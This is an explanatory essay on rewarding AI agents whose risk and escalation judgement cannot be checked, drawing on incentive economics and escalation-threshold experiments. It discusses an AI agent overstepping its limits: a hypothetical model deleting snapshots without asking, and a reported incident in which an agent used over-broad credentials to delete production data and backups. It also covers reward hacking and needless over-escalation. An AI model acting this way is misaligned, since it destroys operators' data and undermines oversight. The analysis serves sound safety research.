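# Reward design when a trained system's judgement on risk or escalation cannot be verified

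## The problem: rewarding a model whose judgement cannot be checked

Reward design is the part of AI training in which a developer decides which of a model's behaviours earn a high score. Training then makes those behaviours more frequent. Some behaviour, such as writing code, can be easy to score because a program can run the code and check whether it passes its tests. But a model that works with tools on live systems also has to judge, repeatedly, how risky an action is and whether to take it or leave the decision to a human. Often the developer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the model judged well.

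Task performance here means the part of the model's behaviour whose result the developer can check. Judgement means the model's assessment of how risky an action is and whether it should decide alone. A model escalates when it hands a decision to a human, or stops to ask, instead of acting. Judgement is unverifiable when the developer cannot check it reliably, in time or at acceptable cost, so no reward can track it accurately.

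### One ticket, from instruction to update

Suppose a model maintains a company's servers, and its developer rewards it for closing tickets. The disk of a database server is 96 per cent full and last night's backup failed, so the model receives a ticket to free some space and get the backup running. It finds 400 gigabytes of snapshots (copies of the database from earlier dates) that nobody has opened for fourteen months. Deleting them would solve both problems, but it might also destroy the only copy of records that the finance department needs for a tax inspection. The model can delete the snapshots, or it can write to the database team and wait.

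Suppose the model deletes them. Disk usage falls to 60 per cent and the backup runs. A checking program confirms both and closes the ticket, and the model gets a reward of 1. If it had written to the database team instead, the ticket would have stayed open and the reward would have been 0.

A reward is a single number attached to what the model did. It comes without an explanation and depends only on what the designer chose to measure. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and 0 otherwise. Because this reward leaves out the electricity bill, it does not train the thermostat to save electricity. The server model's reward likewise leaves out the finance department's records.

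The policy is the rule the model uses to pick its actions. In every situation, it assigns a probability to each thing the model could do next. The thermostat's policy might be to switch the heater on below 70°F and off above it. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, including the ticket and the list of files. The possible actions are the next pieces of text, some of which are commands that a server will execute. The language model's policy is stored in its numerical parameters rather than being written by a person. On the snapshot ticket, it might give a 70 per cent chance of deleting and a 30 per cent chance of asking.

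In reinforcement learning, the model observes a situation, acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. After the snapshot ticket, the model is slightly more likely to delete old files without asking, both in that situation and in similar ones. *RISE* (2026) points out that widely used algorithms give every piece of text in an attempt the same credit, so the update treats harmful steps the same as helpful ones. Listing the files, deleting them unread and restarting the backup all get equal credit. Over many attempts, these errors in credit average out for steps that lower the reward, but not for steps that harm only something the reward leaves out.

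In verifiable-reward training, often written RLVR, a program checks the final result and sets the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the example of a suite of software tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model on mathematics problems whose answers a rule could check and on programming problems that a compiler could evaluate. For these tasks the company chose not to use a learned reward model, a second network that predicts how good an answer is. It had found such networks open to reward hacking, in which the model in training learns to score well without doing what the designer wanted. A developer who wants to reward judgement that a program cannot check therefore has to use a less reliable reward.

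An incident similar to the snapshot ticket happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, a coding agent was working in a staging environment, a separate test copy of the system, when it hit a problem with its credentials. While trying to fix this itself, it used an access token with far broader permissions than its purpose required and deleted a storage volume with one command. The volume also held the backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and reports that the deletion took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with a machine-written summary, reports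 a 30-hour outage.

Few people would dispute that the agent should have stopped to ask, but it is harder to say how much its judgement was to blame. Techzine blames the infrastructure equally, because it did not require confirmation before a destructive command. The agent's later admission that it had acted on unverified assumptions is only more generated text, so it does not settle the question.

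### Why judgement resists checking

At PocketOS the mistake was impossible to overlook. Most errors of judgement leave fainter traces.

One reason is that a risk is a probability, while a ticket has a single outcome. Suppose the model put the chance that somebody still needed the snapshots at 5 per cent, and nobody ever asked for them. That outcome is consistent with a risk of 5 per cent, but also with 1 per cent or 40 per cent. A model that ran a 40 per cent risk of destroying company records would avoid doing so three times in five, and each time it would receive the same reward as a careful model. Over many tickets, the developer can check the model's calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the model should be right on about nine in ten of the tickets where it put its chance of being right at 90 per cent. But this check requires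 many comparable tickets, and the developer must know how each one turned out.

Often it won't know, because serious harms are rare or late. The checking program closes the snapshot ticket within minutes, but the tax inspection may come in two years, long after the developer has finished training the model and probably replaced it. If a certain kind of deletion destroys something important once in a thousand times, a training run with 300 such deletions has about a 74 per cent chance of containing no disaster, and all 300 will then look like good work. Developers also can't let disasters happen in order to learn from them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about far more dangerous systems, which nobody can safely deploy where they could do serious harm just to observe whether they do. Developers therefore use stand-ins such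 as simulated servers, and then somebody has to judge how much the stand-in reveals about the real thing.

Escalation is particularly hard to assess because it prevents the harm that would have proved it right. Suppose the model does ask, the database team, short of time, moves the snapshots to an archive, and nothing goes wrong. Nobody will find out whether the question was necessary unless someone later opens the archive. Other tickets don't leave even an archive to check. If the model asks before restarting a database at noon and the engineer on call decides to wait until night, no record will ever show what the noon restart would have done. Justified and overcautious escalations look the same afterwards, since all that can be observed is that an engineer lost fifteen minutes, and this causes considerable statistical problems.

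The person checking the model's work may also know less than the model. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On such tasks, approval does not indicate correctness, and training on approval makes matters worse because the mistakes that survive are disproportionately those that reviewers miss. They write about AI systems that do safety research, and their argument applies only partly to models working on servers, because a senior database engineer who reads the command log can probably spot a reckless deletion. It applies more as models work faster, and on larger systems, than any engineer can follow.

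Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the central challenge as getting a reliable reward signal when human supervision is scarce or less capable than the supervised system. It cites earlier tests of four oversight methods, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Researchers have proposed oversight protocols and made some progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

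These difficulties come from two kinds of missing information, which the economics of contracts has long distinguished. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this distinction to rewards. A contract cannot make payment depend on something that nobody observes, or on something that people observe but cannot prove, at reasonable cost, to the court that would enforce it. In reward training, the process that computes the reward plays the court's role.

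Nobody knows what the restart at noon would have done, so somebody has to find out. In the case of the snapshots, the engineer on call already knows that the model was careless, because the log shows that it deleted 400 gigabytes without opening a single file. But the checking program only measures disk usage and backup status, so her knowledge doesn't affect the reward. The developer could give her a button that lowers the reward, but would have no easy way to tell a justified press from one made out of tiredness or irritation. When somebody already knows whether the model judged well, the developer needs a trustworthy way to get that person's knowledge into the reward.

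The comparison with contracts seems to hold even though a model, unlike a hired worker, has no interests of its own until its developer trains it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this difference as an objection and answer that a conflict arises as soon as the stated reward differs from what the designer values, because training follows the stated reward. This makes the problem more ordinary than talk of conflict suggests. The server model can learn to delete snapshots just because deletions close tickets, without any secret wish to delete them.

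### When the model should escalate

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives an exact benchmark for good escalation from two costs, although nobody can directly check whether a model meets it. A wrong action costs c_w, and an escalation costs c_l, the human's time. A correct action costs nothing, and a wrong action costs more than an escalation, since otherwise there would never be a reason to escalate.

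Let p be the model's probability of being right. Escalating costs c_l for certain. Acting costs c_w with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p) × c_w. Escalation is the cheaper choice when c_l is smaller than (1 − p) × c_w, and rearranging gives the rule:

escalate when p < 1 − c_l/c_w

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If a wrong action costs 4 and an escalation costs 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent. A missed escalation is a case below the threshold on which the model acts alone, and a needless escalation is a case above it that the model hands over. With costs of 4 and 1, each kind of mistake has a price:

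| Probability of being right | Average cost of acting | Cost of escalating | Better choice | Avoidable cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1 | escalate | 1.00 (missed escalation) |
| 70% | 1.20 | 1 | escalate | 0.20 (missed escalation) |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1 | either | 0 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 1 | act | 0.60 (needless escalation) |
| 99% | 0.04 | 1 | act | 0.96 (needless escalation) |

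Close to the threshold, neither mistake matters much. Far from it, a missed escalation can waste up to 3 (when the model is certain to be wrong), while a needless one never wastes more than 1. Needless escalations can still waste more in total if they are common enough. A model that hands over a thousand tickets on which it was 99 per cent sure wastes 960, as much as 320 of the worst possible missed escalations, and a model that always escalates saves the company no work. Whether an escalation counts as missed or needless depends on the odds at the moment of decision, so a missed escalation still counts as one even if things happen to end well.

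The threshold depends on how bad a wrong action would be compared with asking a question. If it would be only twice as bad, the model should act whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If wrongly deleting the only copy of the company's records would be a thousand times as bad, the threshold is 99.9 per cent. The job therefore needs more than one threshold, and the high ones are the hardest to apply. Distinguishing a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time from one that is right 99.5 per cent of the time takes many hundreds of tickets with known outcomes, and the actions that need this test are the ones whose harms are rare.

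The rule also depends on how accurate p is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the model's estimates shifts the threshold it applies, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. A model that overrates itself by 15 points will act alone whenever its true chance of being right is above 60 per cent. On a ticket where that chance is 65 per cent, acting alone costs 1.40 on average, while asking would cost 1. A model that underrates itself by 15 points will ask whenever its true chance of being right is below 90 per cent. The thresholds that current models apply in practice vary widely.

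The rule above assumes that the human gets the decision right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption in a model of a junior AI agent that can pass its work to a senior one. If the senior agent is right with probability q, the threshold at the last step falls to q minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the loss from an error. With an error loss of 4, an escalation cost of 1 and a senior agent that is right nine times in ten, the threshold is 65 per cent instead of 75, because escalating is less useful when the senior agent may also be wrong.

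*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) treats the cost of caution differently. The model either acts or holds, and holding has a cost only if acting would have been right. The threshold becomes the cost of a wrong action divided by the sum of both costs, so costs of 4 and 1 now give 80 per cent. This suits decisions where the only downside of caution is a missed opportunity. An engineer who answers a question about snapshots spends the time whether or not the question was needed, so a cost on every escalation fits the server model better. Both versions take the costs as given, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju concede that in practice the costs of errors and human review may be uncertain or change with the context.

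A developer could write the rule into the server model's instructions today. But to reward the model for following it, the developer would need the true p on each ticket, or at least a reliable verdict on whether the action was right, and has neither. The developer does have a count of closed tickets. How does the model's judgement change when the reward depends on that count? Economists have studied this question in employees who do several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. And what else could the developer reward, so that the model asks about the snapshots when it should and otherwise gets on with the work?

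## How rewarding task results weakens unrewarded judgement

Employers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils for the tests and neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled the opponents' worry mathematically and showed that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus even when the employer can measure the rewarded task perfectly.

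Older theories of incentives usually assumed that an employee had a single task. In that case a bonus raises effort, and the main argument against a large one is that it makes the employee's income risky. When there are several tasks, a bonus also draws attention away from the unrewarded ones. A model that manages servers and is rewarded for closing tickets has an incentive to neglect careful judgement, just as teachers paid for test scores have an incentive to neglect their students' curiosity.

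### The multitask model

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee decides how much effort to put into each of several activities. The effort benefits the employer but has a cost to the employee. The employer sees only signals of the effort, which contain random error, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of signal. The employee chooses the efforts that maximize pay minus the cost of effort. A high rate on a signal with a lot of random error makes pay uncertain, and because the employee dislikes risk, the employer has to pay extra to compensate for that uncertainty.

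Suppose there are two activities and only the first one produces a signal. The best rate for it is

rate = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + r × σ² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are the employer's benefits from a little more of each activity. C11 and C22 measure how fast each activity becomes more costly as the employee does more of it. C12 measures how much more costly one activity becomes when the employee does more of the other. r measures the employee's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the random error in the signal.

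The sign of C12 matters most here. If it is positive, the activities compete, as when time spent drilling pupils for the test makes it harder to teach them to think. The best bonus rate is then lower, because some of the effort the bonus encourages is taken from the other activity. The rate can even fall below zero when the unmeasured activity is valuable enough, because the employer cannot reward that activity directly and can only encourage it through pay by making the competing activity less attractive. If C12 is negative, each activity makes the other easier, and the best rate is higher.

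The most extreme result concerns a contractor remodeling a house for a homeowner who can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether it is careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that how demanding the job is for the contractor depends only on the total hours, not on how they are split between speed and care. They also assume that the contractor will work some hours without a bonus, because people often take some pleasure in their work. With a fixed payment, the contractor has no preference about how to split those hours and can follow the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for speed, however small, every hour goes into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

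This proof also assumes that the job is worthless if none of the work is done carefully. That assumption is too strong for most jobs, but it is more plausible for a model that manages servers, since one careless deletion of the company's only financial records can cancel out the value of many closed tickets.

Employers seem to hold back on bonuses roughly as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where a franchisee pays royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and keeps the rest, while the manager of a similar restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no explicit bonus on sales or profit. They argue that franchisees look after the restaurant's long-term value because they own it, whereas a manager with a sales bonus would neglect it. They chose this case because it fits the theory, so it is weaker evidence than a test. In a survey of research on incentives,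 Prendergast (1999) cites studies in which employees responded to contracts by shifting effort towards the paid activities. Prendergast also predicts that complex jobs, which give employees many chances to shift their effort, will mostly lack explicit performance pay.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses a simplified version of the model, without risk aversion and with invented numbers. The server model chooses t1, the amount of work it puts into closing tickets, and t2, the amount of care it puts into judgement. Together they cost

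(t1² + t2²)/2 + k × t1 × t2

where k, between −1 and 1, measures how much the activities compete. The developer rewards task work at a rate a, the task weight. Nobody can verify care, so it earns no reward, but the model starts with some inclination m to take care anyway. It therefore acts as if it were maximising a × t1 + m × t2 minus the cost. At the best choice, a little more of either activity brings in exactly as much as it costs:

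a = t1 + k × t2

m = t2 + k × t1

Solving these two equations gives

t1 = (a − k × m)/(1 − k²)

t2 = (m − k × a)/(1 − k²)

as long as neither comes out negative. If one would, the model does none of that activity. With k above zero, every increase in the task weight lowers t2, although nothing about the value of care has changed.

The developer values the result at b1 × t1 + b2 × t2 minus the cost. Suppose it raises the task weight slightly. Task work increases, and each extra unit is worth b1 − a after its cost. For every extra unit of task work the model gives up k units of care, and each lost unit was worth b2 − m after its cost. The developer should stop raising the weight when the gain equals the loss, which happens when b1 − a = k × (b2 − m). So the best task weight is

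a* = b1 − k × (b2 − m)

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the same answer if r is zero and B2 is the part of the value of care that the model's own inclination does not already cover.

Take b1 = b2 = 1, m = 0.6 and k = 0.5. The best weight is then 0.8, although a closed ticket is worth 1:

| Task weight | Task work (t1) | Care (t2) | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.420 |
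| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.527 |
| 0.8 (best) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.587 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.560 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.480 |
| Judgement verifiable, both rewarded at full value | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.667 |

A developer who rewards tickets at their full value gets a model that takes very little care, and loses 0.107 compared with the ideal in the last row. Cutting the task weight to 0.8 recovers only about a quarter of that loss, because it returns task work to exactly the ideal level but leaves care far below it. The remaining loss of 0.08 equals (b2 − m)²/2, so it depends only on how far the model's inclination to take care falls short of what care is worth. Adjusting the task weight can't remove this loss, so the developer has to make judgement verifiable or strengthen the model's inclination to take care.

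Lowering the weight on tickets also works only if the model has some inclination to take care. With these numbers, once m falls below about 0.42, the developer does best to reward tickets at full value and accept a model that takes no care at all, because a smaller weight would lose more value in task work than it would gain in care. This result depends on the example adding the values of tickets and care together, so that tickets are worth something even without care. Under the house contractor's assumption, careless work is worthless, so giving up on care would never make sense.

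Rewarding tasks instead increases care when the two activities support each other. With k = −0.5, the best task weight rises to 1.2, and care rises from 0.8 with no task reward to 1.6 at that weight. This could happen if learning how the company's databases depend on one another makes a model both faster at closing tickets and better at spotting dangerous deletions. With k = 0, care stays at 0.6 whatever the task weight. That is still less than the developer wants, but the reward for tickets has no effect on the shortfall.

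### Noisy measures and distorted ones

Whether a better measure of task performance would help depends on what is wrong with the current one. The economist George Baker developed this point in a 1992 article. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two separate properties, distortion and risk.

A measure is risky, or noisy, when chance moves it up and down. It is distorted when the actions that raise it are not the ones that create value. Suppose the program that checks tickets wrongly rejects one good result in ten, at random. The server model will learn more slowly, but the errors will average out over thousands of tickets and it will learn the same behaviour. The program that closed the snapshot ticket may measure disk usage and backups without noise, but its measurements are distorted, so more training only makes the model more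 reliable at deleting files without reading them.

Noise and distortion both appear in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. Noise enters through σ² in the denominator and matters only because the employee is risk-averse. Distortion, which comes from competition between activities, enters through the numerator and remains even when measurement is perfect. A standard training algorithm maximizes average reward without penalizing variance, so for an AI model the denominator mostly drops out. The formula then gives the developer a reason to weaken a reward because of distortion but not because of noise, although noise still makes training slower and more expensive.

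For the same reason, a rough measure of what the model should learn can be more useful than an exact measure of something else. An engineer's hurried opinion on whether a deletion was reasonable may be very noisy and still guide the model better than an exact reading of disk usage, provided her errors aren't all in the same direction.

### From pay to reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the multitask argument to AI in 2018. One of their examples from economics is a garage that pays its mechanics for completed repairs, which gives them a reason to recommend repairs. The garage can easily count repairs, but it can't easily tell whether a diagnosis was honest. Their AI example is a self-driving car, which a developer can reward for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can hardly reward for making room for other drivers. They conclude that the developer may have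 to weaken or remove the reward for arriving quickly to protect the behaviour that it can't reward reliably.

They also discuss the opposite approach, which is to reward something much broader. If an employer sells the firm to the employee, the employee bears all the consequences of every decision and no longer has a reason to neglect any of them. The nearest equivalent for an AI system that tags photographs would be to reward it for the social network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad press, as well as for correct tags. For the server model, it would be a reward based on the whole company's performance over several years. This reward would leave out much less, but it would arrive years late and a single ticket would barely affect it, so it would be less distorted but much noisier.

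Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room, so it knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase, even if her contract mentioned only boxes. They explain this by the implied terms that law and custom add to every human contract, which lead the worker to expect that she would have to pay for the damage, lose her reputation or feel ashamed. All of this is part of m in the worked example. Society supplies much of it for employers, but an AI model has only what its training has given it.

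*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that keeps optimising a fixed reward. It describes the world as a list of attributes, all of which people want more of, but the reward covers only some of them. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum value.

Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward covers. This would increase the reward, so the system would not yet have reached its best state.

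The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each rewarded attribute and zero of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's own run, which starts with high diversity and well-being, total value rises for a while, then levels off and falls.

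Ending at the floor isn't necessarily a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. A second theorem gives conditions under which the outcome is disastrous. Roughly, if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, then optimisation eventually takes total value below any given level. The damage comes late, which is a reason to limit how hard a system optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that propose doing so. A developer could stop training the server model while the number of closed tickets is still rising, but without a way to check the model's judgement, the developer would have to guess when to stop.

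Both theorems depend on competition between the attributes. Raising any attribute tightens the constraint, so k is in effect above zero everywhere, and the model can't represent a skill that improves both closed tickets and judgement. The system in the model also has no inclination of its own towards the omitted attributes, so they fall to their minimum, whereas care in the worked example falls only part of the way.

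Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the system to hold every omitted attribute constant while it works, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to require when the omitted attributes are numerous and partly unknown. The second is for a human to check the state of the world at regular intervals and change the reward to cover whatever now matters most. This guarantees improvement if the system changes the world slowly enough between checks and wastes no resources. But the human has to see the state of every attribute and be able to reward whichever one needs attention. A developer who can't tell whether the server model's judgement has declined can't do either, so the second remedy doesn't work when judgement can't be verified.

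*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes the most sweeping claim, that optimising any AI agent under limited evaluation necessarily leads to reward hacking. In its model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the developer's real goals, which the agent has partly absorbed. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the share that comes from the evaluation.

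From this they calculate a distortion index for each dimension, which is the weight the agent gives it divided by the weight it deserves. If a dimension deserves weight w and the evaluation rewards it at rate r, the index is

λ × r/w + (1 − λ)

If the evaluation does not cover a dimension, the index for that dimension is only 1 − λ times the weight it deserves. Suppose closed tickets and judgement both deserve a weight of 1, λ is 0.5, and the evaluation rewards only closed tickets, at a rate of 1. The index is then 1 for tickets and 0.5 for judgement. If quality grows with the square root of effort, judgement gets 20 per cent of the effort instead of the 50 per cent it deserves. Doubling the reward for tickets leaves the index for judgement at 0.5 but cuts judgement's share of the effort to 10 per cent.

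The index could help developers notice that they reward long or pleasant answers too heavily. It is less informative about judgement, because every uncovered dimension gets the same value. If developers can't check the server model's caution about either deletions or restarts, the index can't show them which will weaken more. Wang and Huang report no experiments and list tests of their predictions as future work.

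Wang and Huang's proof relies on a separate assumption about behaviour as well as on their axioms. The first four axioms state that quality has several dimensions, that evaluation covers fewer of them, that the agent responds to evaluation, and that its resources are finite. Wang and Huang intend these to be undeniable, and they more or less are. The separate assumption is that the agent acts as if it were maximising quality with the weights just described, which already give uncovered dimensions less than they deserve. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption and a fixed budget, in which more effort for one dimension always means less for another. Wang and Huang accept that the effect weakens when effort on a covered dimension also improves an uncovered one.

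The fifth axiom supports the claim about tools. Each new tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and some fixed fraction of the pairs of tools add one each, since the agent can combine tools wrongly even when it uses each one correctly. The number of dimensions therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. Suppose one pair in ten matters and the developer can evaluate two dimensions per tool. With 10 tools, the evaluation covers every dimension. With 100 tools, it covers about a third of the 595 dimensions, and with 1,000 tools it covers 4 per cent. This part of the argument is sound if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, which seems plausible. A server model that can delete files, restart databases and change access rights creates risks that testing each tool separately would not find.

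Wang and Huang's conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without limit doesn't follow. It assumes that distortion rises steadily as coverage falls, which their earlier result doesn't establish and their own formula contradicts. If the evaluation covers nothing, every dimension has the same index, 1 − λ, and the agent divides its effort exactly as the developer would like. With equally valuable dimensions, square-root returns, λ = 0.5 and r = 1, the loss peaks at about 6 per cent of the ideal value when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, and is zero when it covers none or all of them. The harm in their model comes from rewarding some dimensions and not others, which agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's result that no bonus can be better than a bonus on part of the job.

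### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

In the multitask model, the employer has to pay enough to keep the employee and to compensate for risk. A developer can ignore both requirements because the server model isn't paid and can't resign. This simplifies the theory without changing its central result, since Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion.

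A more serious difference is that rewards in training change the model itself by selecting for certain behaviour, so any effect on its caution remains after the developer stops computing rewards. An employee who neglects care because of a bonus presumably still knows how to be careful and may start again when the bonus ends. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that reinforcement learning can modify an AI system's goals in response to its earlier actions, which most economic models don't allow for. The worked example treated m as a constant, but training can reduce m, so the example may understate the damage. A developer can also use training to increase m, which most employers have little hope of doing with their staff.

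The fixed salary also has no exact equivalent in training. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, but if the developer removes the reward for closing tickets and puts nothing in its place, the model stops learning from tickets and keeps its existing habits. Shrinking the reward does not help either if it is the only one. A model that gets 0.1 for closing a ticket and 0 for asking has the same best policy as one that gets 1 and 0. The task weight matters only relative to another reward or to some constraint on the model.

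Developers often supply such a force by penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With the usual form of this penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of deleting by e^(a/β), where a is the task weight and β is the strength of the penalty. On the snapshot ticket, the model started with a 70 per cent chance of deleting. That chance rises to 86 per cent when the task weight equals β, and to 98 per cent when it is three times β. The starting 30 per cent chance of asking corresponds to m, and a large enough task weight reduces that chance to almost nothing.

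It is also less clear what counts as effort for a model, which doesn't get tired. The closest match is probably computation. Reading a sample of the snapshots before deleting them uses tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. If tokens or time are limited, less remains for closing the ticket. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) treat computation as an AI agent's budget, in a model based on the economists'. They find that a larger budget lets a designer get more output but doesn't change which mixtures of qualities a reward can produce. If this also holds for the server model, giving it more time to think won't by itself change the balance between closing tickets and taking care.

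Effort could also stand for the limited capacity of the model's parameters, so that learning one skill leaves less room for another. That seems a weak source of competition in a large model, because knowledge of databases helps with both closing tickets and exercising caution. Or effort could stand for the training budget. A developer can run only so many training attempts, and those used for ticket-closing exercises can't be used to teach caution. This competition is real, but it comes from the developer's choices, not from anything in the model.

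Some reassuring results from economics also do not apply here. The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that an employer who doesn't know everything an employee might do can still do well with a simple reward proportional to output. AISI's agenda notes that this holds only if the employee cannot severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage. A server model with permission to delete databases could do such harm in many ways, and the developer may not have thought of all of them.

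The developer doesn't need a theory of effort to explain why rewarding task results discourages escalation, because asking about the snapshots forfeits the reward however little computation the question takes. In the contractor's case, care and speed competed for the same hours, but here being careful means not doing what earns the reward. The conflict is weaker if the ticket system waits for the engineer's answer and still gives credit when the model finishes the job afterwards, so its strength depends partly on how the developer records an escalation.

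This suggests that judgement needs two values of k, one for assessing a risk and one for handing over the decision. Risk assessment may well improve along with task performance, since a model that understands the company's databases will do both better, but handing over the decision directly conflicts with task performance. A reward for closed tickets could therefore make the server model better at recognising a dangerous deletion but less likely to ask before carrying it out. The theory doesn't specify either value, so only experiments on trained models can determine them.

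## What trained models do now when only results are rewarded

The theory doesn't establish how strongly a reward for results discourages escalation in a real model, so it helps to know how readily existing models escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, two from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families, on decisions that people had made. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. Unlike the server model's developer, the researchers had records of what people decided, so they could calculate how often each model was right.

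To find each model's escalation threshold, the researchers added to each case a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule, for example that lenders approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. They then fitted a straight line to the model's escalation rate against this accuracy. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50 per cent.

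These thresholds ran from 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100 per cent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. Size doesn't predict the threshold. It was higher for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller (81 per cent against 56), but lower for the larger GPT-5 model (53 against 91). The researchers had not yet told the models how bad an error or an escalation would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini in its ticket system might unintentionally get a model that escalates far less often.

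The researchers then removed the sentence about accuracy to measure the models' own confidence. If a model now escalated 30 per cent of certain loan cases, as it had when the stated accuracy was 85 per cent, they inferred that it estimated its own accuracy at 85 per cent. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case, or 66 per cent. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76 to 97 per cent, while their actual accuracy ranged from 75 to 80 per cent. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80 per cent was close to its actual accuracy of 78 per cent, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments. The method assumes that a model responds to its own uncertainty as it does to a stated accuracy, which may not be true.

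Overconfidence did not reliably lead a model to escalate too little. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97 per cent, and still escalated most of its cases. A model's confidence and the confidence level at which it acts are therefore separate properties, and a developer has to measure both.

### Teaching the rule without the estimate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the thresholds. They assumed that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75 per cent the right threshold, and counted how many decisions followed that rule:

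| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason at length. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but made it escalate less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate worked calculations that read the accuracy from the prompt, convert it into an error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and escalate if the result exceeds 1. The model then made almost every decision correctly, even about films, which the training had left out. Without the accuracy sentence in the prompt, however, its score fell from 100 to about 84 per cent. Its arithmetic was still right, but it made up the accuracy,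 usually between 75 and 85 per cent.

Even the 84 per cent figure overstates the model's skill, because some of those decisions didn't require an accurate estimate. If a wrong action is fifty times as bad as an unnecessary question, the model should act only when it is at least 98 per cent sure, so any estimate between 75 and 85 per cent leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate matters, the model was right in only 48 to 68 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning had taught it to use a probability but not to estimate one. On the snapshot ticket, it would have to estimate the chance that the finance department still needs the files, because that figure isn't provided.

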